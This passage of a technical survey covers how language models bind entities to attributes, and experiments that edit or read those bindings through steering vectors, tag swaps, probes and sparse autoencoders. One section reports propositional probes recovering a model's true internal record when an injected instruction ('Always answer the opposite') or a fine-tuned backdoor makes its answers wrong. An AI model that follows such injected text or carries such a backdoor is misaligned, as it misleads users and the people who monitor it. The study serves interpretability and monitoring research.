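A relation may also be spread over many tokens, in which case an edit has to change all of them consistently. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) studied this with prompts that list an 8 × 8 grid of YES and NO cells, in which the YES cells define which column each row points to. Every row points to its own column in the "clean" prompts, while in the "corrupt" prompts several rows point to the same column and the correct answer to the question is different. The experiment runs the model on a corrupt prompt, changes the activations at selected YES and NO tokens at layer 5, and measures how far the model's preference between the two answers moves towards its clean-run value (0 is no movement, 1 is full recovery).

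The linear path adds to each token the difference between that token's activations in the clean and corrupt runs. The shape path keeps the mean of the tokens' activations fixed and changes only their arrangement around it. A subspace path gradually turns the subspace that the arrangement spans. The study also rotated the arrangement, using random rotations as a control. Another control, "centroid only", adds the tokens' average difference to every token.

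| Edit | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one vector per token | 1.006 | 0.996 |
| Shape only | 1.006 | 0.995 |
| Subspace | 1.006 | 0.995 |
| Random rotation | 0.478 | 0.603 |
| Same vector at every token | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Random noise of equal size | 0.024 | 0.023 |

(The 8B model couldn't do the task even without edits.)

Addition works well here if each token gets its own vector. More elaborate paths did no better, either at the end or along the way. A single shared vector had no effect, presumably because changing the map turns some cells from YES to NO and others from NO to YES, and these changes mostly cancel when averaged. The swap vector averaged to zero for the same reason.

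The order of the vectors also matters. When Kobrosly shuffled the clean vectors across the tokens, recovery was only 0.14 on the 70B model and 0.09 on the 405B model. Using the clean arrangement from a different prompt worked fully, but the clean map was the same in every prompt, so this doesn't show that a stored set of vectors could install an arbitrary relation.

Full recovery is also less impressive than it looks, because the linear path ends by replacing the edited tokens' activations with those of the clean run. At layer 5 of 80 (or of 126, in the larger model), this is close to retyping the words. The experiment also replaces one whole map with another and scores the answer about it, so it doesn't test whether one row can change while the other seven stay the same, as in moving Alice without moving Bob.

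### Steering often fails with a single attribute

Steering vectors are unreliable even when there is nothing to bind, so binding may not be the reason an edit to one of two entities fails. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using questions with two possible answers. The vectors worked on average, but they moved the model away from the desired answer on about a third of the questions. That proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

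Disagreement between the individual activation differences averaged into the steering vector predicted that a behaviour would be hard to steer. So did overlap, along the steering direction, between activations with and without the behaviour. Both suggest that no single direction represents the behaviour well. More data wouldn't fix this, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same model and behaviours, found that about 150 examples were enough for a stable vector in most cases. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the individual differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall. Agreement therefore helps to compare how steerable behaviours are, but making the training data more uniform isn't enough to make a behaviour steerable.

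Whether steering works can also depend on the layer. Billa applied the model's output matrix to the activation at each layer and recorded how often the top word was already the right answer. Across 24 families of concepts and five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, it was about 0.5 on two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 on the larger ones. A trained linear probe was a poor guide to where steering works. It classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

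In one demonstration on that model, adding a vector from London to Paris at layer 22 of 26 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of vector had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer. Someone who tried only that layer might have concluded that such vectors couldn't change the model's record of the city.

With two entities, however, the layer this method recommends could be a bad choice. The method favours layers where a "Paris" vector directly raises the probability of the word "Paris". Adding such a vector at the last token will push the model towards "Paris" whether the question is about Alice or Bob. An edit to a binding probably has to come earlier, before the model has looked up the answer, and the method gives little guidance at those layers.

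Experiments with two entities therefore need a single-entity baseline that applies the same vector, at the same layer and strength, to texts that mention only Alice. If the edit changes her location to Rome in 60% of those texts and in 55% of the texts that also mention Bob, binding explains very little of the edit's failure rate.

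## Swapping the tags that bind two entities to their attributes

A tensor product holds both cities in one activation, so swapping them requires a different vector for each pair of cities. If each city stays at its own token, an experimenter can instead leave the cities alone and swap the tags that bind them to people. Feng and Steinhardt did this in 2023, and their result is the strongest evidence that adding a fixed vector can change which entity has which attribute. However, the edit has requirements that ordinary text often doesn't meet.

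### A tag for each pair

In the main task, a text says that two people live in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model is then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, it has to connect Bob with Thailand and recall Thailand's capital. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta.

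On the binding ID account, the model gives the first pair one tag and the second pair another, whoever and whatever is in them. The activation at each of the four words is then a sum of content and tag:

Alice: content(Alice) + e₀

France: content(France) + a₀

Bob: content(Bob) + e₁

Thailand: content(Thailand) + a₁

The tag for a person (e₀) and the tag for that person's country (a₀) are different vectors, but the model treats them as a match. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches his. (With a longer list of entities, this lookup gets more complicated.)

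The account makes two predictions that the researchers could test before knowing what the tags look like. One, called factorizability, is that the activation at a word should contain everything about that word that matters for the answer. Replacing the activation at "Alice" with the one at the first person's name in another text, say "Carol", should therefore make the model place Carol in France, and it did. When the researchers replaced the activations for both the person and the country in the first pair, the model matched the new person with the new country. When asked about Alice, who was no longer in the activations, it spread its probability roughly evenly over the candidates.

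The other prediction is that binding doesn't depend on position, as it would if the model simply paired each person with the nearest country instead of using tags. LLaMA applies a token's position during attention, at every layer, rather than storing it in the activation, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two people until they had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries shifted the answers slightly towards whichever country appeared later, regardless of who the question was about. They treat this shift as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each country's typical log probability before checking which one scores higher.

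### Four edits and what they predict

Nobody can observe a tag on its own, because it always comes added to some content. But a swap needs only the difference between two tags, and averaging can isolate that:

Δ_a = mean(h at the second country) − mean(h at the first country) ≈ a₁ − a₀

The countries vary at random, so their contents cancel in the average. The same calculation for people gives Δ_e. Each calculation applies the difference-of-means recipe to two places in the text. Averaging cancelled the swap vector itself in the tensor product, but here it cancels only content that isn't needed for the edit.

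Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences from 500 samples. Their "mean intervention" on the countries adds Δ_a at "France" and subtracts it at "Thailand", at every layer. The intervention on the people does the same with Δ_e. The four cases are editing neither, only the countries, only the people, or both. The accuracies below are measured against the original text, so a successful swap should bring them to zero.

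| Words edited | Tags of Alice, France, Bob, Thailand | Accuracy about Alice | Accuracy about Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The score compares only the two candidates from the text, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would get about 50%. Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gives each person the other's city. The last row is stronger evidence, because either edit alone reverses the answers but the two together restore them. We would expect this if the model matches tags, but not if the edits caused general damage. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher in every case, so the edit passes the strength-matched control.

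The swap also changes answers that require further reasoning. In a harder task, the question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and then asks which colour Elizabeth, one of the people in the text, likes. Without a swap, LLaMA-65b answered 73% of questions about the first person correctly and 79% about the second. A perfect swap should reverse right and wrong answers, reducing accuracy to about 27% and 21%. After swaps of either kind, accuracy was 24–25% for the first person and 26–28% for the second.

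The scores don't show whether there were other changes, such as a general loss of confidence or damage to some other fact about Alice.

### Tags are points in a shared space

Tags seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which distance determines how well the model can distinguish them. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs' tags in LLaMA-13b, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new tags made from combinations of Δ(1) and Δ(2), the differences between the first tag and the next two. The model could distinguish the pairs again when their new tags were far enough apart, even when some of the coefficients were negative, but accuracy stayed near 50% when the tags were close together. If tags were arbitrary labels, these combinations would probably have been meaningless to the model.

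Tags from one task also work in another. For texts with three people and three countries, the researchers erased the tags and added replacements estimated from a different kind of text. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.87 with tags from texts that list all the people before all the countries, 0.80 with tags from sentences about favourite foods and 0.71 with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. It was 0.30 without tags and 0.31 with random vectors (chance is 0.33). The tag vectors can therefore be reused across tasks, unlike a vector for "Alice's city is Paris". The researchers found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the edits worked better in larger models.

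### Requirements of the edit

The experimenter must know which tokens carry the tags. This is easy when each name and country is a single token in a fixed template, although even there the token after a person's name also carried the tag and needed editing. In a task with short biographies, each attribute is a whole sentence. Replacing the activation at the sentence's first token didn't move the attribute to another person, because the remaining tokens still held the rest of the attribute.

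The vector must also be a tag vector, which can only rearrange what the text already contains. It can give Alice Bob's country, but moving her to Italy would require changing the content at "France". A swap also requires edits to both sides. If an experimenter adds Δ_e at "Alice" and leaves Bob alone, both people have tag 1, and the account predicts that the model will place both in Thailand.

These experiments used only two or three entities. The researchers froze the activations at later tokens, but an edit made while the model processes text normally would change those activations too.

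Finally, models don't use tags for some tasks. In one, the model reads the options of a multiple-choice question ("A: Positive", "C: Negative") before the question. Replacing the activations at "ative" and the following white space with those from a text with the letters swapped almost completely changed which letter the model gave. If the model used tags, this should have had no effect, because the end of "Negative" would hold only the option's content and tag. The model apparently stores the letter together with the option, a mechanism Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

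### The tag may be a place in the order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for what information the tags encode. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and end with "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activation at the box's letter in this final sentence and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the value of one component increased steadily with the box's position in the list.

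Pushing the activation along that component moved the answer down the list. In one text, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Pushes of one to six steps changed the answer for the first box from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The three-step push should have given "coat". Dai and colleagues' explanation for such errors is that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step sometimes stays within a range or jumps over one.

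These pushes also amplified whatever the activation already had along the component. A second version was purely additive. It took the average difference, within the subspace, between boxes in place k and boxes in first place, and added that to the activation:

x ← x + α (mean in place k − mean in first place)

The results followed the same pattern.

"Order" here means the sequence in which the boxes appear, not their token positions. Adding filler words at the start of the text moves every box to a later position without changing the order, and the component's value was almost unrelated to the amount of filler. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving activations to different positions has little effect, since the model could write the order into the activation first and not use position afterwards.

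Even when texts mentioned the objects and boxes without relating them, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", the order of the objects and the order of the boxes still matched along the component nearly as closely as before. So the subspace mainly encodes the order in which things are mentioned, not what belongs to what. Order and binding coincide in these templates, but where they differ, editing "Alice's tag" may only change her place in a list.

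Dai and colleagues edited the question and not the list, so the model's record of the boxes did not change. The edit therefore can't affect a separate question about Box M, but it also redirects only one lookup. To make the change last, an experimenter has to repeat the edit at each new mention of Box Z.

When each person has several attributes, a single order isn't enough to identify one of them. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a low-dimensional subspace with one direction for the entity's index and another for the relation's index, like the rows and columns of a table. Patching activations along these two directions made the model predict the attribute in the corresponding cell.

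### When networks learn tags

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used a subtract-and-add edit to study what makes a network develop tags. They trained small models from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary and each sequence had new pairings, so the models couldn't memorise them.

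The edit acts on the last token, which is the query. One ID vector is the mean activation at that token when the query names the first entity, and the other is the mean when it names the second. For a query about the first entity, the edit subtracts the first vector and adds the second. The researchers estimated the vectors on half the entities and tested them on the rest, counting a "flip" only if the model gave the other entity's attribute. The flip rate was 100%, so the vectors don't depend on particular names.

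The flip rate was also 100% in a network without attention, a plain multilayer perceptron that receives the whole sequence as one long vector. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the architecture. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies. It fell to 44% when each token served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. Names and cities rarely swap roles in ordinary language either, yet large pretrained models do have tags, so the 44% result probably doesn't carry over to them directly.

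Li and Webb studied when a similar edit starts to work during training, using a different task in which the model sees a pattern such as ABA or ABB and has to complete a new example of it. The edit, made at the third token, subtracts the mean activation for one pattern and adds the mean for the other. With a vocabulary of 500 or more tokens, the edit began to work at about the time the model learned the task. With 50 or 100 tokens, the model first reached high accuracy through a statistical shortcut, and the edit began to work only long afterwards. A much smaller model seemed to skip the shortcut. With 50 tokens, the edit already flipped 96% of this model's answers when it first mastered the task, compared with 0% for the larger model. A model can therefore answer correctly without having a representation that the edit can act on.

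### Finding the subspace from what the model reads

The difference between the average activations of first and second entities includes whatever distinguishes them, whether or not the model uses it for binding. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead searched for directions based on how they affect the model's answers. They used Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 in which each activation vector has 5,120 numbers.

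The method starts with a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." and moves both pairs' tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model can only guess who lives where. It then adds a small vector x at "John" and −x at "Mary", and a small vector y at "Spain" and −y at "Singapore". Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct answers. It is 0.5 when x and y are zero, and it rises if the model treats x and y as matching tags. If matching follows a rule of the form

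F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀH y

then the matrix H contains everything about which directions match, and one can compute it as the second derivative of F, once with respect to x and once with respect to y. A singular value decomposition then ranks pairs of directions by how strongly they restore the binding.

To check the result, Feng and colleagues used texts with three people and swapped the parts of two people's activations that lie in the top-ranked directions. They asked about all three people and reported the lowest of the three accuracies, so any disruption to the person whose tag they hadn't touched would lower the score. Fifty directions were enough to swap any two of the three people, although the method had found them using only two-person texts. Random subspaces of every size failed. A subspace trained directly to swap people in two-person texts could not swap the second and third person.

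This exchange is linear but not additive, like the matrix that swaps roles in a tensor product, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the tags in advance, only which tokens to edit. There may be many of these, because a text can hold several copies of each tag. Phrases such as "the former" and "the latter" carried the tags of the people they referred to.

### Reading bindings when the answers are wrong

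The subspace can also help to read bindings. Feng and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise names, countries, foods and occupations at individual tokens. They then assigned each attribute to the person whose name had the most similar activation within the subspace. This method, called propositional probes, produces a list of propositions such as "Carol lives in Italy". Each test text contains six propositions, three about each of two people.

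They compared the probes with the model's own answers to direct questions, first on normal texts and then in two situations that cause wrong answers. In the "injection" rows below, the text begins with "Always answer the opposite." For the backdoor, they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. The first two columns of figures show how often all six propositions were right. The other two show the overlap with the true set, which is the number of propositions in both sets divided by the number in either.

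| Text | All right: answers | All right: probes | Overlap: answers | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, injection | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, injection | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, injection | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
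| Stories in Spanish, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The injection had almost no effect on the probes. This is perhaps not surprising, because a model that follows the instruction to answer the opposite has to work out the true answer first. In the backdoor case, which is harder, the probes recovered most of the content but rarely all six propositions. On normal texts, asking the model was at least as accurate as probing it.

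A changed answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the binding changed. The injected sentence changes the answers about Alice and Bob without changing the model's record of who lives where, and a steering vector could do the same. Reading the bindings after an edit would help distinguish these cases, but the probes aren't yet precise enough for texts with several entities. Their similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second and third of three people, even though swaps between those two worked. The probe results, like the model's answers, also depend partly on the order in which names and attributes appear.

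The last test concerned gender bias. Each text gave the occupations and genders of two people, and the model had to give the gender of one of them, such as the CEO. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the gap was much smaller for the probes. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias enters both when the model binds a gender to a person and when it answers, so correcting the tags would address only the bias from binding.

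## How the model looks up a bound attribute in a longer list

The tag swaps worked on texts with two or three people. With ten or twenty, a model has to pick one attribute out of many similar ones, and it relies only partly on a tag for each pair. Researchers have worked out the entire lookup in one very small network.

### An address and a payload

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) reverse-engineers a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a longer account by a member of the same project, gives the details. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a value and a comma, as in "Alice lives-in Paris,". The prompt ends with a query that puts the relation before the entity, so the network can't just continue a phrase it has already seen. The network has to output the matching value, and after training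 on 16 million examples it did so without error.

Layer 0, the first layer, has two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens. At the comma after each fact, one head writes the fact's entity and relation, and the other writes its value. Linear probes recover the entity-relation pair from the first head's output and the value from the second's, both with 100% accuracy. Layer 1 compares the query with the entity-relation pair at every comma and copies the value from the comma where the pair matches.

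The network could have learned an unrelated address for each of the 1,000 entity-relation pairs. Instead, the address is very nearly a sum:

address(Alice, lives in) ≈ μ + u_Alice + v_lives-in

Here μ is a vector that all addresses share. The formula explains 99.8% of the variation between the pairs' average addresses. This may seem surprising, since the bag of concepts was useless because it was a plain sum.

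A sum is enough here because each fact has its own comma. Suppose that the query is also a sum, and that a comma scores 1 for the right entity and 1 for the right relation. For the question "Where does Alice live?", the comma for "Alice lives in Paris" scores 2, while those for "Alice works in Rome" and "Bob lives in London" score 1 each. Attention exponentiates the scores, so if the network scales them up enough, nearly all the attention goes to the comma whose fact matches both the entity and the relation. In the actual network, the correct comma had the highest score in every test prompt, by an average margin of more than 100.

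Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, interprets attention as a soft form of unbinding, and the resemblance to a tensor product is close. If attention weighted each payload by its raw score instead of the exponential, the output would be

Σ payload_i (address_i · query)

which is the table Σ payload_i ⊗ address_i multiplied by the query. But the network never has to store that table in one activation, because the facts stay at separate tokens.

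If two facts did share a vector, the sum would fail. For "Alice lives in Paris" and "Bob works in Oslo", the combined address is

(u_Alice + v_lives) + (u_Bob + v_works) = (u_Alice + v_works) + (u_Bob + v_lives)

so it would fit equally well if Alice worked and Bob lived somewhere, and nothing would connect either of them to Paris. A model that keeps several bindings at one token needs something more, such as the separate directions for the current and previous entity that Bogdan and Lindsey found. *Order by Scale* describes another solution, in which a small transformer encodes the order of two items by giving their vectors different weights in the sum.

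### Moving an address

If the additive form holds, adding u_Bob − u_Alice at a comma should turn Alice's fact into Bob's, whatever the relation and the value. The project's interventions instead replaced whole addresses. First the researchers copied the address that matched the query onto the comma of a different fact. The network's output then did not clearly favour either value, as expected when two facts have the same address. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the network switched to the other fact's value. The gap between the two values' logits (the scores that the network turns into probabilities) went from 24.46 in favour of the original value to 24.49 in favour of the other. So the edit, like the tag swap, has to change both facts.

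*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* found something similar in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Within the subspace that holds the grid of entities and relations, the study computed the average difference between activations for one index and the next. Adding that difference at tokens in the question lowered the original answer's logit and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell. In these models, the two parts of the address mostly reflect the order in which the text introduces entities and relations, such as "second person", whereas in the small network they stand for a particular entity and relation, such as "Bob" for the entity. This difference becomes important in longer lists.

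### What sparse autoencoders missed

An experimenter who doesn't know the address might look for it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, or latents, from a large dictionary. Many latents correspond to recognisable concepts, so the experimenter might try to build edits by subtracting one latent's direction and adding another's.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 1,024 latents on the address head's output and on the full activation after layer 0. The reconstructions kept over 99% of the variance, and the network still solved the task perfectly when it ran on them. The researchers then searched for the latent that best identified each entity, relation, value or pair, as measured by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active in exactly the right cases.

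| Variable | Site | Mean F1 of the best latent |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 0.778 |
| Value (the payload) | Full activation | 0.958 |
| Entity-relation pair | Full activation | 0.195 |

A linear probe on the same full activation identified the pair every time.

The low score for pairs is roughly what an additive address predicts. If the address is an entity part plus a relation part, a dictionary can describe it with one latent for each entity and one for each relation, without a thousand more for the pairs. The mediocre scores for entities and relations are harder to explain. A likely reason is that training rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, and latents that cover several entities, or only some of one entity's facts, can achieve this. The probe does better because its training data include the right labels. Wattenberg and Viégas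 had warned of such "dark matter", relational information in a model that a list of its features doesn't reveal. The project's write-up calls its result a small example of the concern, not a full demonstration.

Someone with only this dictionary could probably change Paris to Rome, since the payload has clean latents. Reassigning Paris from Alice to Bob would be much less reliable, because there is no latent for "Alice's city", and the best latent for Alice would fail to activate on some of her facts or would activate on other people's. This problem can't be detected from the reconstruction, which is near-perfect anyway.

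Latents can sometimes control a relation, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) studied a network that encodes order by relative weight, and found a latent whose value tracked how much more the network attended to the first item than to the second (correlation 0.807). Scaling this latent swapped 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of those where it was active. Recording only whether each latent was on or off would have missed this.

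### Three ways to find the same food

The small network looks facts up by identity, while the tags of Feng and Steinhardt seem to encode order. Pretrained models use both, along with a third kind of signal, according to Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Take the text

*Ann likes ale, Joe likes jam, Pete likes pie and Tim likes tea. What does Tim like?*

A model can get to "tea" by any of these mechanisms:

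- Positional: Tim is in the fourth pair, so retrieve the food in the fourth pair.
- Lexical: retrieve the food whose token carries the name "Tim".
- Reflexive: follow a pointer to the word "tea" itself.

The reflexive mechanism lets the model find an answer that comes first in its clause. For example, if the list includes "Tim likes tea" and the question is "Who likes tea?", a lexical lookup would need Tim's token to contain "tea". This is impossible because attention only carries information forward. The model can instead copy a pointer to Tim onto the later word "tea". It then retrieves that pointer through "tea" in the question and follows it back to Tim.

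Ordinarily all of the signals lead to the same food. To separate them, the researchers used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, with a second text:

*Joe likes ale, Ann likes pie, Pete likes jam and Tim likes tea. What does Ann like?*

They replaced the first text's activation at the last token, just before the model retrieves an answer, with the corresponding activation from this text. The inserted activation carries the signals "second pair", "Ann" and "pie". In the first text, the second pair leads to jam, Ann leads to ale, and the pointer leads to pie. The model's answer therefore shows which mechanism produced it, and "tea" would mean that the patch had no effect.

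"Pie" is ambiguous, because the model might already have retrieved it as the second text's answer. To check, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger changed the answer in the second text to "cod", which the first text doesn't mention. Patching at the same layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier activation evidently contained a pointer, which has no effect if its target is missing from the first text.

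### Position fades in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these interventions on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it was imprecise and accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that fitted none of the mechanisms came from groups close to the one it pointed to. The other two signals, lexical and reflexive, each pick out a single group. Of these two, the reflexive signal dominates when the answer comes first in its clause, and the lexical signal dominates when the answer comes last.

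Tests on lists of 3 to 20 groups showed the positional signal losing its hold on the middle as the list grew. Longer lists also make longer texts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the longest. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. (Far heavier padding, around 10,000 tokens, did weaken the lexical signal and blur the positional one further.)

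They summarised the mixture in a formula that scores each group i as a possible source of the answer:

score(i) = w_pos N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex [i = l] + w_ref [i = r]

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups p, l and r. N is a bell curve centered on p, with a width σ that depends on p, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the group. The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b's average predictions for combinations of p, l and r, then tested it on held-out combinations. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means identical.

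| Version of the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional signal without the blur | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, without the blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

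Predicting from position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than treating all the groups as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group and the model often selects another. The formula describes what happens when the signals conflict, which is rare in ordinary text but happens when an edit changes only one of them.

The balance also depends on the model's architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the test on 22 models with lists of 20 entities. The positional signal had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that use rotary position encoding (a standard way of supplying token positions to attention) uniformly in every layer. The lexical or reflexive signal had the largest share in the other nine, which vary the encoding between layers. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

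These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that had the same training but different position encodings. Restricting the encoding to layers that see only nearby tokens cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. It also lowered a linear probe's accuracy at identifying an entity's place in the list from 95% to 83%. An edit to position that works in Qwen2.5 may therefore have much less effect in Gemma 4.

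### Changing one signal out of three

Feng and Steinhardt's averaging removed anything specific to a name or a country, so their tag vector can't contain a lexical or reflexive signal. The missing signals hardly matter with two people, because one is first and the other last, and position dominates at both ends of a list. They matter more in a list of ten, where eight people are in the middle. The perfect flip rate that Li and Webb reported for their small networks also came from lists of two pairs.

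Suppose Alice is fifth of ten, and an edit gives her the eighth person's tag. The lexical signal still leads from Alice to Paris. If it adds 2 to Paris's score, while the positional signal now adds 1.5 to the eighth city and 1 to the seventh and ninth, the model still answers "Paris". With a weaker lexical signal, the eighth city would win, but its neighbours would be close behind and might sometimes win. (The numbers are made up, but the formula has this shape.) In another experiment on Gemma-2-2b, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed only the positional signal, by patching the answers' own tokens in the list, and left the lexical signal pointing to the original answer. The success rates were close to those for the positional signal in the last-token patch, where that signal was strong at the ends of the list and weak in the middle.

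Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, changed the signals separately and together. Their prompts placed nine objects in nine boxes, and they looked at attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B that find the right box. In these heads, one subspace of two or three dimensions matches boxes to the question by order, and another of nine or ten dimensions matches them by the object's identity. Exchanging two boxes' contents in either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging them in both subspaces moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The experiment measured attention, not answers, and an exchange isn't an additive edit, but the result suggests that an edit has to change both signals.

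The choice of layer adds a further difficulty. In Gemma-2-2b, the reflexive signal at the list's tokens matters in layers 6 to 12, and the positional and lexical signals matter in layers 12 to 19, so an edit at layer 15 comes too late for the reflexive signal. Some edits, however, work about equally well throughout the text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) edited tags in CodeLlama-13B that track what happens to objects in boxes. Edits to the tag that marks an object as existing succeeded less often in the middle of the text than at either end, while edits to the tag that marks it as removed had a roughly constant success rate.

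Editing the payload should avoid most of these problems. If an experimenter changes the content at "Paris" to Rome, the positional and lexical signals still lead to that token, and the model retrieves Rome. A reflexive pointer made before the edit might still point to Paris, but it has little effect when the city comes last in its clause. Changing Alice's city this way may therefore work in much longer lists than swapping her tag with someone else's. The drawback is that the edit vector depends on the cities involved.

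Any such test also needs a baseline without edits, because models lose track of long lists even when nothing is edited. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from a model's single-pair accuracy to chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, this threshold ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, and 24 was the longest list in that comparison. The threshold for Pythia-12B was 4, so even a perfect edit to one of ten entities would often appear to fail in that model.

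## Several entities' traits stored in one vector

In a long list, Qwen3-32B retrieves a fact from the token that holds it. But it also stores a copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens, alongside Bob's own trait. Bogdan and Lindsey studied how the model keeps the two traits separate in one activation, and what it uses the copy for.

### A probe that sorts traits into slots

The researchers prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight fictional characters. Four sentences about each character imply one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They recorded the activation at the full stop of every sentence, at layer 45 of 64. An ordinary linear probe has one direction per trait, so at the full stop of a sentence about Bob it might detect "patient" but couldn't show whether the trait belongs to Alice or Bob.

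The multi-slot probe has several complete sets of trait directions, called slots. (These slots share a single activation, unlike the separate storage places that Greff and colleagues call by the same name.) Slot k turns the activation h into a score for each trait:

z_k = W_kᵀ h

Each character also has a router, which computes from the same activation how much weight α_k to give each slot. The prediction for that character is

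softmax(Σ α_k z_k)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At Bob's full stop, Alice's router can therefore favour one slot and Bob's router another. Training adjusts the slots and routers together to predict the traits of all the characters described so far. It doesn't specify what any slot is for.

In the four-slot probe, one slot specialised in the character being described, wherever that character came in the list, and another in the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. It did much worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable long afterwards.

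Overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two, 54.2% with three and 56.3% with four. The gain of 17 percentage points from one slot to two is about what the probe would get by learning only the previous character's trait, since 28 of the 144 predictions per prompt (19%) concern that character. Llama-3.3-70B showed nearly the same gain, from 29.7% to 46.6%.

The weights of the two slots have a correlation of only 0.11. By the spillover calculation, a moderate edit along "the current entity is tall" should hardly change the readout of "the previous entity is tall". The rotation code of Wattenberg and Viégas would also produce nearly unrelated directions, but a rotation preserves similarities. If "calm" and "patient" were close together in one slot, they would be equally close in the other. In fact the two slots' patterns of similarity between traits had a correlation of 0.34, so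 the prior-entity slot doesn't look like a rotated copy. An experimenter who wants the vector for "the previous entity is tall" probably has to estimate it from texts and can't derive it from the current-entity vector. (Probe weights also depend on what noise the probe has to ignore, so the model's own vectors may be more alike than this suggests.)

### Changing what Bob's token records about Alice

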